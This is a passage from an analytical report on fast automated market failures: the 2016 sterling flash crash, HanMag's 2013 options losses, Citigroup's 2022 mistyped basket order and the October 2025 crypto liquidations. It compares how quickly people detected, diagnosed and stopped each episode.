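CME's pause is one candidate. The E-mini's pause in 2010 came just before a recovery, but most of sterling's fall came after CME paused sterling futures. The pound was down 1.8% when the futures stopped trading and lost about 7% more in the next 25 seconds.

The pause could have done harm by removing information. Many dealers and trading firms use futures prices to value the pound. When futures trading stopped, their software lost one of its main reference prices just as orders on the main spot platform were also running out. According to the BIS executive summary, as quoted on the blog Trading Game, this encouraged further withdrawal by firms that relied on data from the two markets. Pounds could still be sold in the spot market, so this pause, unlike the E-mini's, may have driven away buyers without stopping sellers.

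The timing fits this account. Buyers' and sellers' prices stayed close together until 00:07:14, futures trading paused a second later, and two seconds after that almost no buyers were left. The Bank of England's test also fits, because the selling no longer explains the fall from about the time of the pause. However, Noss and colleagues wrote only that their result "might support" the idea, and that it was hard to know how much weight to give it.

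They had good reason to be cautious. The gap between prices began to widen just before the pause, so at least some buyers were already leaving. The pound's fall had also sped up, from about 0.1% a second in the first eight seconds to about 0.25% a second in the four seconds before the pause. From the pause to the low, it averaged just under 0.3% a second. These rates come from rounded prices and an approximate time for the low, but they don't suggest a sudden change when futures trading paused.

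A steep fall also triggers the pause, so the same rush to sell may have caused both the fall and the disappearance of buyers. The pause may have mattered more by keeping buyers away for longer, turning a fall of perhaps 3% or 4% into one of 9%. Testing this would require records of which firms' systems withdrew and what data each one was using, and nobody has published them.

### The hour, the hedgers and the staff

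The BIS concluded that the time of day played a large role in the crash. At seven minutes past midnight in London, New York had closed and Tokyo had not yet opened, so few people were trading sterling. A sale that the market would absorb at midday could use up most of the available buy orders. The hour can explain why the market was fragile, but trading is thin at that time every night and the pound hardly ever falls by 9%, so something else must also have happened on 7 October.

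Sales to hedge options seem to have been important once the fall began. Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24. The customer will use that right only if the pound is worth less than $1.24. When the price is $1.26, the bank might protect itself by selling £30 million in advance. At $1.24 it might need to have sold £50 million in total, and at $1.20 perhaps £90 million. A fall from $1.26 to $1.20 would lead the bank to sell another £60 million, whatever it thought the pound was worth, and those sales would push the price down further.

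Stop-loss orders have a similar effect. The BIS said the options "appear to have played an important role", but only that the stop-loss orders "may" have had an impact. Neither can have started the crash, because both kinds of selling begin only after the price has moved.

The working group also thought that the staff on duty had made the fall worse. Those working outside London hours had less experience of trading sterling, less expertise in which algorithms suited the conditions, and lower risk limits, which restrict how much currency a trader may hold. The limits seem the most plausible part of this explanation. Even an expert would have had little time to use their experience in a crash that reached its low in 40 seconds, but a higher limit could have let a dealer keep buying without asking anyone. It is impossible to say how much difference this made without knowing what the limits were.

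### How far was software to blame?

On the day of the crash, traders blamed the fall on computer-initiated sell orders, as Nag (2016) reported in *'Flash crash' decimates sterling*. Software certainly determined the speed of the fall, because Sinclair found that the decline started on several platforms within microseconds, and no human trader can copy a price change from one platform to another that quickly.

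Worlidge, Beale and their co-authors at the Bank of England built a simulated market with traders who followed different strategies at different speeds, and matched it to data on the pound and the dollar. The way the model's high-frequency traders behaved when prices moved caused flash crashes without any malfunction. Such traders could therefore, in theory, cause a crash like the one in sterling, but the model is not evidence that they did.

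The evidence from the night itself is mixed. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech given soon after the BIS report, lists the withdrawal of both human and automated traders among the causes. Some of the automatic selling began with human decisions, such as a customer's choice of a stop-loss level or a bank's decision to sell options. The FCA study found that high-frequency traders belonged to the group that kept buying, although it did not separate them from hedge funds and asset managers.

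Sean Lee, a veteran trader quoted by Pound Sterling Live, believed that the crash would not have happened when hundreds of bank traders sat at their desks and quoted prices "no matter what the conditions". This seems too generous to the old system, since markets also crashed in 1929 and 1987, as Salmon pointed out. Salmon thought flash crashes differed from those earlier crashes in their speed and their almost complete reversal.

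None of this identifies the trigger. One early theory involved a Financial Times story about French president François Hollande's call for tough Brexit negotiations. A market analyst quoted in IBTimes UK's *Pound hit by 'flash crash' in Asia before limping back up* suspected that a news-reading algorithm had set off the fall. The BIS found that a news report unfavourable to sterling appeared shortly after the fall began and contained no new information. If this was the same story, it can't have been the trigger, though it might have added a little to the selling.

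Another possible cause is a "fat finger" error, in which someone types the wrong amount or price. The BIS could not rule out either this or market abuse, but found little or no hard data to support them. It had not investigated the conduct of individual banks or traders. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* (2017), regulators had been looking at the activity of a trader at the US bank Citi in Japan. Citi said its operations had worked properly in a thin market. In June 2018 the FCA still could not say precisely what had caused the crash, and listed both human error and a badly calibrated algorithm among the possible causes.

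No public study of spot sterling has used records as detailed as those for the E-mini in 2010. Thomson Reuters' data are anonymous and cover only a small part of the market. Without better records, researchers can say only that software probably made the fall faster and may have made it deeper.

### The low and who decided it

Trading platforms and brokers reported different lows for the pound that night. Thomson Reuters first reported a low of $1.1378 on its platform, but then cancelled that trade because it was out of line with the others, leaving $1.1491 as the lowest. investingLive's *Forex news and economic data headlines 7 October 2016* (2016) recorded that the broker IG first showed a low of $1.12 and changed it to $1.18 the same morning. Finance Magnates' *Thomson Reuters Officially Confirms GBP/USD Lowest Spot Rate* found lows at other brokers ranging from below $1.10 to above $1.20.

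| Low | Fall from $1.26 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1378 | 9.7% | Thomson Reuters, before it cancelled the trade |
| $1.1491 | 8.8% | Thomson Reuters, lowest confirmed trade |
| $1.1500 | 8.7% | Thomson Reuters' separate "market low" |
| $1.1840 | 6.0% | Bloomberg |
| $1.18 | 6.3% | A group of banks |

Some of these differences arose because buyers disappeared from some platforms more than from others. Other differences depend on what counts as a price. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Markets Media that the company's "market low" required at least £5 million of trading within three minutes, so that one tiny trade could not set it. Bloomberg's figure combines prices from different dealers, which makes extreme prices on a single platform less visible.

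The choice of a low mattered because many customers' orders with their dealers depended on it. Risk.net's *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reported that a group of banks were looking to agree on a common low of $1.18, more than 4% above some traded prices. Suppose one customer had told a bank to sell £1 million if the pound fell to $1.16, and another had offered to buy £1 million at that price. With a low of $1.18, neither order would be filled. The pound ended the day at about $1.24, so this would help the first customer and hurt the second.

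| | If the low is $1.15 | If the low is $1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with a stop-loss order at $1.16 | Sells for $1.16 million or less, and is at least $80,000 worse off by the evening | Keeps the pounds |
| Customer with an order to buy at $1.16 | Buys for $1.16 million, and is $80,000 better off by the evening | Buys nothing |

A low of $1.18 protects the first customer and deprives the second of a profit. It does not help someone with a stop-loss order at $1.20, because the pound fell below that level by either measure.

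There is a reasonable case for a common low, because without one, identical orders at two banks could have opposite results, and a few small trades on an almost empty platform could trigger a large number of stop-loss orders. But people did trade below $1.18. The banks also had money at stake, because a bank that had already sold pounds at $1.15 for a customer's stop-loss order could lose heavily if the order no longer counted. The dealers set the standard for their own customers, whereas exchanges and a regulator decided which share trades to cancel after the 2010 crash.

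For the customer with the stop-loss order at $1.16, the recovery window could therefore stay open for hours after the pound rebounded. It depended on a decision by banks, not on how quickly anyone reacted during the crash. Guy Debelle, who chaired the BIS committee behind the report, said its lessons had fed into work on a global code of conduct for currency trading. Those lessons included how traders might best determine the low or high in such an event.

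The BIS reported that no bank or other firm important to the whole financial system suffered material losses, and that the crash had little effect on other markets. BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* says that some traders still lost heavily, and that the retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, around 5% of its net profit.

The price recovery was also incomplete. The pound fell again later that day and was down more than 3% for most of it, before ending 1.5% lower at $1.2427, according to City AM's *Flash crash and extreme trading slams sterling*. Investors were worried that Britain would leave the EU's single market, so part of the day's fall was probably unrelated to the crash.

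Salmon warned that a flash crash could do more lasting damage if it came at a worse moment. Currency markets set benchmark rates at fixed times, and investment funds and companies use these rates to value what they own. Lenders and exchanges also use market prices to decide when a trader must put up more cash. If the pound had been at its low during one of these calculations, the false price could have led to demands for cash and further forced sales, even after the market had recovered.

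## Three later cases: HanMag 2013, Citigroup 2022 and crypto liquidations in October 2025

Since Knight's loss, a small South Korean broker, the London office of a large bank and the customers of crypto exchanges have all suffered fast automated losses. These cases differ from the earlier ones in size, in what went wrong and in who could stop the trading, so they help test whether those were typical.

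### HanMag Securities, 12 December 2013

HanMag was a broker that traded options on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large Korean companies. It used a program licensed from a software firm, whose employee entered the interest rate and other inputs. Before the market opened on 12 December, the employee should have calculated one of these inputs by dividing the number of days until the options expired by 365. The employee divided by zero instead, according to the Supreme Court of Korea (2023).

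According to the bankruptcy trustee's explanation in the judgment, the program normally used its inputs to calculate the highest price it would pay and the lowest it would accept. Within those limits, it traded when recent trades and the best waiting orders indicated a profit. The faulty input left it without limits, so it followed other traders' prices without checking whether they made sense.

The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives an example from just after the open, when anyone could sell a certain option for 32.5 points or buy it for 34.55. HanMag's program offered to sell it for 0.51 or buy it for 62.65. An order to sell at 0.51 trades with the highest bidders first, so HanMag would not have received 0.51 every time. But the order allowed sales at any price down to 0.51, and the program sent thousands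 of orders.

HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, a little over $40 million, in 143 seconds, according to Song (2014) in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. HanMag counted 36,100 mistaken orders, according to the Financial Times' *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*. PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025), based on a talk by a Korea Exchange director, gives a figure of 39,000 trades. Either figure works out to at least 250 a second.

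An employee noticed the mistake and unplugged the computer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish*. This was a quick response compared with Knight's 45 minutes. But HanMag had only about 20 billion won of equity, which would have lasted 62 seconds at the average loss rate of 323 million won a second. The actual time could be somewhat shorter or longer, because nobody has published the loss second by second.

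The exchange's director said HanMag was one of the few firms without an automatic kill switch. It was also short of capital, and its managers had been urging traders to put profit ahead of the risk rules.

#### Getting the money back

HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to delay settlement, but the exchange paid the other side of the trades the next day. Even some of the foreign banks that had traded with HanMag were frustrated that the exchange did not cancel the trades at once, two people told the Financial Times. An exchange official replied that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order, whose loss of 550 million won was below the 1 billion won minimum. The other parties would also have had to agree. The *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), from the country's financial regulator, the FSC, described the same obstacle and proposed letting the exchange cancel dangerous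 trades itself.

Most of the firms that had profited voluntarily returned the money. Cassia Capital, a hedge fund registered in Singapore, did not return the roughly 36 billion won it had made. That was 78% of HanMag's loss, so the firms that cooperated could have held only about a fifth of the money. HanMag sued, and its bankruptcy trustee continued the case.

Under Korean law, someone who makes a contract by mistake can usually cancel it, unless the mistake was grossly negligent. Even then, they can cancel if the other side knowingly exploited the mistake. The courts found HanMag grossly negligent, partly because it had let an employee of an unlicensed firm enter numbers that affected its orders. They did not find that Cassia had exploited the mistake. Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened, quoted the same way before and after that day, and made a good share of the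 trades at prices close to the options' expected value. The Supreme Court upheld this result in April 2023, more than nine years after the trades.

The ruling makes it difficult to recover money from another automated trader. The courts thought Cassia had probably used software similar to HanMag's for the orders it placed after the open. If a fund's orders are already waiting when someone else's program goes wrong, the fund can profit without anyone there noticing the mistake, and the victim will struggle to prove that anyone did. The Supreme Court added that an unusual price is not enough to prove that someone noticed.

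Other brokers paid for most of the failure. According to Risk.net's *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*, the exchange had used 41.1 billion won from a fund its member firms paid into, and every member lost part of its contribution while the exchange paid nothing. The exchange won a lawsuit for reimbursement, but HanMag, bankrupt since February 2015, had almost nothing left. BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that the exchange recovered 3.4 billion won.

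In September 2014 the exchange began rejecting or correcting derivatives orders priced more than 1% to 5% away from the last trade, depending on the product. This limit would have caught the order to sell at 0.51, which was about 98% below what buyers were offering, even if nobody had noticed the fault. The exchange also introduced a kill switch for brokers and a procedure for dealing with large mistaken trades, which it planned to extend to shares in 2016, according to Yoon (2015). A kill switch that works only when a broker requests it might not have saved HanMag, whose own employee needed more than two minutes to act.

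### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's failure began when a trader made a typing error, and the same trader stopped it. The UK's FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) contain the most precise public timeline of any case discussed here.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to protect the bank against a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

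The trader did check the size. But a data feed was down, and the form used −1 in place of the missing index price, so it showed a value of −58,000,000. That looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. A separate tool for building such baskets was also down that morning.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader dismissed all the others, which were soft warnings, with one click. A warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the system could not find the value. A final box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

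| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to continue until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

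Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was still more than 400 times what the trader meant to sell. The controls were mostly limits on individual shares, including a hard block on any single order above $2 billion. The London desk had no hard block on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA found that it would have prevented the incident if London had used it too.

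#### Fourteen minutes

The sales began at 8:56:40. Within five minutes, the MSCI Europe ex UK index, which covers shares in 13 continental countries, was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators said only that the fall "coincided" with the sales, and part of it may have had other causes. It was a public holiday in Britain, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual.

Citigroup had two teams that should have caught the error. The staff who normally watched the bank's own orders were on leave, and another desk was covering for them. That desk's screen showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, but the desk did not pass them on. It was busy calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. The second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader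 cancelled the sales, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error partly by luck. At 9:07 they opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a $1.075 billion position that would gain if shares rose. Instead, the bank had an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing quickly. They went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Detection had taken more than ten minutes, and the rest of the response took about three and a half.

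Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling, so the fines together exceeded the trading loss. The PRA was severe partly because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018, when another mishandled order cost the bank $2.7 million. Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup added a control that blocked whole baskets above $4 billion.

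Citigroup stopped the trade in time to prevent most of the sales and limit its own losses, but it could cancel only the orders that had not yet executed. The market had already fallen by then, and the stop came too late to help anyone whose stop-loss order had sold shares near the low.

The trader had 14 minutes largely because the execution program was designed to trade slowly. It spread the orders over the rest of the day based on each share's usual volume at each time of day. Unlike the program behind the large sale in 2010, it would not have traded faster in response to higher volume that morning. If it had sent the whole basket to the exchanges at once, the trader would have cancelled far too late.

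### Crypto liquidations, 10 and 11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, US president Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) calls the forced sales that day the largest in the history of crypto markets. Most of the damage came from software closing customers' positions as designed, and nobody had mistyped an order or forgotten to update a server.

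#### How an exchange closes a customer's position

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin but never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the trader deposits only part of the contract's value as collateral. A trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000 loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) uses much the same example to show why an exchange needs a way to avoid owing winning traders more than it can collect from losing ones.

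The exchange therefore doesn't wait for the full 10% fall. When the collateral drops below a set minimum, the exchange's software takes over the position and sells it, which is called liquidation. The sale can push the price down and bring other customers below their minimums, much as one stop-loss order can trigger another. Unlike a stop-loss order, which a trader chooses to place, liquidation is a condition of borrowing.

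Sometimes the software cannot sell at a price that covers the loss. An exchange may first use an insurance fund, and can then resort to auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side without their consent. A trader who had bet on a fall keeps the profit so far but gains nothing from any further fall, and any holdings the bet was protecting are left exposed. Exchanges close these positions immediately because, on systems where customers hold their own assets, they often have no practical way to collect unpaid debts later.

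#### Forty minutes on a Friday evening

The times in the table are in UTC and come from *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* by the data company Amberdata, the 2026 study *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* about the exchange Hyperliquid, and statements by Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | A 40-minute wave of liquidations begins |
| 21:15 | Exchanges liquidate $3.21 billion of positions in one minute |
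| 21:16–21:21 | Hyperliquid closes many winning positions by auto-deleveraging |
| 21:18–21:51 | Binance customers have trouble moving money between their accounts |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their low, according to Binance |
| 21:36–22:16 | Three tokens used as collateral lose their normal value on Binance |

Almost half of the $6.93 billion in liquidations that Amberdata counted in the 40 minutes came in one minute, at 21:15. Hyperliquid auto-deleveraged $2.05 billion of positions that day.

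Buyers and market makers were withdrawing at the same time. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimated the effective number of firms providing liquidity for the average token on Hyperliquid, giving less weight to firms that offered little. The number fell from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00 and recovered to 6.9 by midnight. The pattern resembles those of 2010 and 2016, but these readings are an hour or more apart and cannot show who left during the worst minutes.

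Liquidations may not have sustained the fall by themselves. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the process as "subcritical", which in such models means that each forced sale causes, on average, fewer than one further forced sale. Such a chain dies out unless something else, such as voluntary selling or a lack of buyers, keeps starting new ones.

#### How much did the exchanges liquidate?

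The most widely quoted total is about $19 billion. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* cites figures from the data service CoinGlass of $19.3 billion in liquidations, affecting nearly 1.7 million traders, within 24 hours. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion by 03:00 the next morning. The different periods may explain some of the gap, and the two companies may also have covered different exchanges.

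There is no complete public record to settle the matter. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes the detailed data that would show its intraday liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* notes that it is easy to count liquidations twice, because the trading log it used marks a liquidation on both sides of the trade. The ranking of exchanges by liquidations is also uncertain. CoinGape placed Binance behind Hyperliquid and Bybit, while Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* found the largest liquidations at Binance, OKX and Bybit.

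These totals measure the size of the positions, including the borrowed part, not the amount that traders lost. If every trader had deposited a tenth of the position's value, liquidating $19 billion of positions would have wiped out about $1.9 billion of deposits. The actual average deposit is unknown, and the totals aren't directly comparable with Knight's $460 million loss.

#### One token, two prices

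Prices differed widely between exchanges. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that USDe, a stablecoin designed to stay worth a dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance while trading at $0.99 on two other venues. Binance valued customers' collateral using its own order book, so the USDe they had deposited suddenly counted for about a third less. The software then liquidated some customers' positions, although they could have sold the same tokens elsewhere for almost full value.

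Another token, ATOM, fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance in less than an hour, according to The Defiant's *Who's Responsible for 10/10?*. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported that Binance blamed falls like this partly on buy orders that customers had placed years earlier and left in the order book. These old orders had much the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes of 2010.

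People in the industry still disagree about how responsible Binance was for the crash as a whole. Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, blamed "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies" in a post that CoinGecko quoted and interpreted as an attack on Binance. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations against his company "far-fetched" in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

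Binance's best argument is that the market fell first. Binance said in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that the market reached its low about 15 minutes before the tokens' severe falls began. According to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*, Binance later added that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the problem with USDe. If these times are right, the mispriced collateral cannot have started the crash, though it could still have caused many of the later liquidations.

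The argument is weaker for the transfer problems, which began two minutes before the low. Investor Daily's *Australia spared in Binance pegged asset glitch* quotes Binance's statement that its trading systems "remained operational". But a customer with spare money in another Binance account needed to move it quickly to avoid liquidation, and Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Comments on October 10 Crypto Market Flash Crash* (2026) reports that transfers were delayed for 33 minutes. All of these times come from Binance, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

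#### The rebound and the people it missed

Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to $105,000 and was back at about $112,000 by 12 October, according to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* by insights4vc. It had regained about 40% of the fall. Some days later it was again about 13% below its price on the morning of the crash, as the newsletter writer Molly White noted. Because the recovery was only partial and there was real news behind the selling, 10 October was not a typical flash crash in bitcoin. The falls in USDe and ATOM on Binance were closer to one.

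Liquidated traders did not get even this partial recovery. The next table, which leaves out fees, compares two people who each had a stake in a tenth of a bitcoin when the price was $122,000. One owned it outright. The other had deposited $1,220 with an exchange, which closed the position when the price fell to $111,000.

| | Owner's stake | Borrower's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin at $122,000 | $12,200 | $1,220 |
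| Bitcoin at $105,000 | $10,500 | $120 |
| Bitcoin back at $112,000 | $11,200 | $120 |

The owner regained $700, but the borrower regained nothing because the exchange had already sold the position. If the exchange had waited, the borrower would have had $220 on 12 October. At the low, however, the borrower would have owed the exchange $480 beyond the deposit, and the exchange could not have known that the price would recover.

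Binance did compensate some traders, but as with sterling in 2016, a company with money at stake decided whose losses were recoverable. Its first payment, about $283 million, went to customers who had used one of the three mispriced tokens as collateral. That covered a customer liquidated at 21:40 because of USDe, but not one liquidated at 21:15 because bitcoin had fallen. Two days later Binance promised $300 million more for liquidated customers and $100 million in loans for institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Datawallet gives a smaller total, $328 million, for what Binance actually credited to users.

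#### No common halt

FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that crypto trades at all hours and lacks the automatic halts common in other markets. Each exchange chooses its own safeguards, and nobody could pause trading on all of them at once, whereas regulators can arrange this for US shares.

A pause across all exchanges might have helped. Stéphane Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group, argues that forced liquidations add to the strain on a market at the wrong time. Even five minutes without them at 21:15 would have let buyers return and customers add collateral. But a pause does not remove customers' debts, and if the price is lower when trading resumes, more customers may owe the exchange money they don't have. An exchange that paused alone would take this risk while selling continued elsewhere, and its customers couldn't close their positions. So each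 exchange has good reason to keep liquidating, even if all of them would be better off pausing together.

### Comparison with Knight Capital

HanMag failed even though its employee stopped the fault in 143 seconds. Citigroup's trader took almost six times as long, but the loss was small for Citigroup. Response time mattered less than how much each firm could afford to lose and how fast its software lost money. Knight's recovery window was probably 25 to 35 minutes, while HanMag's was about one minute, which is too short for a person to diagnose almost anything. Citigroup had much more capital, and its program had executed less than 1% of the sell orders it received by the time the trader stepped in.

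At all three firms, a stop worked as soon as someone applied it to the right system. Each crypto exchange could also have switched off its liquidation software, but it would then have taken on the risk that its customers could not pay.

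## Why people acted too late or only partly in time

The seven episodes described so far lasted from about 40 seconds to 45 minutes, and people deliberately stopped only three of them. In the table, elapsed time runs from the start of the damaging trades until the damage stopped growing. Times are Eastern for the first three rows, London for sterling and Citigroup, and UTC for crypto.

| Case | Damage begins | First sign | First known human attempt to limit it | What ended it | Time elapsed |
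|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 2010 | 2:32 p.m., when the large sale starts | Steep fall from about 2:42 | None before the pause | Automatic pause at 2:45:28, then new buyers | 13 minutes |
| US shares and funds, 2010 | About 2:45 p.m. | Trading firms' systems pause at about 2:45 | Firms' staff check prices and risks over the next few minutes | Buyers return by about 3:00 | 15 minutes |
| Knight, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | E-mails from 8:01 | Staff investigate soon after the open | Staff stop the router at about 10:15 | 45 minutes |
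| HanMag, 2013 | Market open | Unknown | An employee unplugs the computer | The same action | 143 seconds |
| Sterling, 2016 | 00:07:03 | The fall itself | None before the low | Buyers return from about 00:07:40 | 40 seconds |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 8:56:40 a.m. | Warnings on the trader's screen at 8:56 | The trader finds the error after opening a risk report at 9:07 | The trader cancels the orders at 9:10:30 | 14 minutes |
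| Crypto, 2025 | 20:50 | Falling prices after the tariff threat | None known that slowed the liquidations | Unclear, but the main wave was over by about 21:30 | 40 minutes |

Detection was the slowest step at Citigroup, where it took more than ten of the 14 minutes. At Knight, staff saw the positions within minutes and spent most of the remaining time on diagnosis, which included trying a fix based on a wrong diagnosis. At the trading firms in 2010, software detected the problem almost instantly, and people took longer to diagnose it and decide what to do. Nobody has published a breakdown of HanMag's 143 seconds, but unplugging a computer is quick, so most of the time probably went on noticing and understanding the problem.

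In the other three cases, no person is known to have stopped the market. The sterling crash reached its low before anyone could have made even a quick diagnosis. CME's software automatically paused trading in the E-mini. The crypto exchanges had 40 minutes, but nobody had the power to pause all of them, so a faster diagnosis would not have helped much.

### Machines faster than human reactions

One explanation is that trading software is faster than people. Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and colleagues produced the best-known evidence, which the university summarised in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). They searched price records accurate to the millisecond, covering many shares on several exchanges from January 2006 to February 2011. They found 18,520 crashes and upward spikes that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or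 about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved at least 0.8% in one direction over at least ten trades.

Johnson and colleagues compared the length of these events with human reaction times. A person needs about a second to react to danger, and a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise they are in trouble. The number of events rose sharply as their length fell below these times. Johnson explains the rise by the fact that very fast programs have to be simple and so have few strategies to choose from. Many of them are therefore likely to do the same thing at once, which moves the price. The team concluded that this kind of trading caused the events, not market rules or mistaken orders.

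Several later studies disagree about the cause, and one had already criticised an earlier version of the work. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and found that 68% began with "intermarket sweep orders", which tell an exchange to execute immediately without looking for better prices elsewhere. The trader must also send orders to take the best displayed price on each of the other exchanges. But the rules protected only that best price, so the main sell order could keep executing at lower prices on one exchange while buyers elsewhere were still offering more. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% this way in less than 400 milliseconds, then recovered immediately. All but the first of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders.

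*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,529 such events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In almost 60% of them, a single market order seemed to have moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. Either a person or a program can send one large order, so such an event does not require many interacting programs. The study's timestamps were accurate only to the second, which is a serious limitation because the events themselves last about a second.

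More precise data have since supported the view that a shortage of orders matters more than who is trading. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a fall rush to buy shares back.

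Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened before the events, and that the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Most events came soon after the main trading session opened or closed, when order books are often thin. The researchers think cancelled orders leave gaps in the book, and any trader, human or automated, can then cause a jump with a market order. They inferred the role of cancellations because they did not have full order-book data.

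These results weaken Johnson's account of what causes the events, but not his point about reaction times. The average event in the Golub study lasted 413 milliseconds, too short for anyone to intervene, whatever started it. If anything, a one-second threshold overstates how quickly people can intervene. The grandmaster who sees the danger in 650 milliseconds is looking at a familiar kind of position, with all the pieces in view, and hasn't yet chosen a move. The fastest known human stop in the table took 143 seconds.

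Speed best explains why people acted too late in the sterling crash. Salmon, the Bank of England's head of markets, joked in a January 2017 speech that it was over in less time than he needed to buy his morning latte. The final stage of the E-mini's fall was much faster. CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy, told the Senate that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had widened to 6.5 points, or 26 times the smallest possible price step, and stayed that wide for less than a millisecond before the automatic pause (Duffy, 2010).

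The speed of the software explains why Knight lost so much money each minute, but it doesn't explain why the firm took 45 minutes to stop the losses, because its staff noticed the problem near the beginning.

### Finding the cause

A second explanation is that people take too long to find out what is wrong. Advanced Trading reported that other traders found Knight's delay "mystifying", because a firm that has just introduced new software usually has its executives and programmers on high alert. But being on alert may have led Knight's staff to look for the wrong cause. They had good reason to suspect the new code, and they made the problem worse by removing it from the servers where it was working.

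The same remedy worked in another failure. In June 2024, CTA, a US market data service, had a problem with its price bands, the limits outside which a share cannot trade. The wrong bands may have triggered trading pauses in some shares. Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* quotes CTA's explanation that a new software release may have been responsible. CTA resolved the problem after 57 minutes by switching to a backup data centre that was still running the previous version.

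The two incidents could easily have looked alike to the engineers involved, because both followed a software change and in both the previous version had been working. But at Knight, incoming orders now carried a flag that the old version would misinterpret. Nobody could have known that restoring the old version was dangerous without already understanding much of the fault.

The trading firms that paused on 6 May 2010 had a different problem, because the possible explanations for the prices called for conflicting actions. If the prices were data errors, a firm should stay out of the market. If they were real but other traders were panicking, the firm could make money by buying. If a disaster had happened, the firm should perhaps sell. A wrong guess could lose a lot of money, so it was sensible to check first.

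Problems were easier to diagnose when they had fewer possible causes. The Citigroup trader had entered the faulty order personally, so had few other places to look. HanMag's employee could switch off the trading computer without knowing that a division by zero had caused the problem. Knight's staff, by contrast, had several systems that might have been at fault.

Sometimes even a long investigation fails to find the cause. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices moved violently for a short time. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes the official report, which found no "clear, single cause" in the records of who had traded. Investigators had the same trouble with the sterling flash crash. If experts cannot identify the cause with months to work and detailed records, traders have little chance of doing so during the crash. Finding a fault inside one firm is usually easier because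 engineers can inspect the programs, but Knight shows that this can also take too long.

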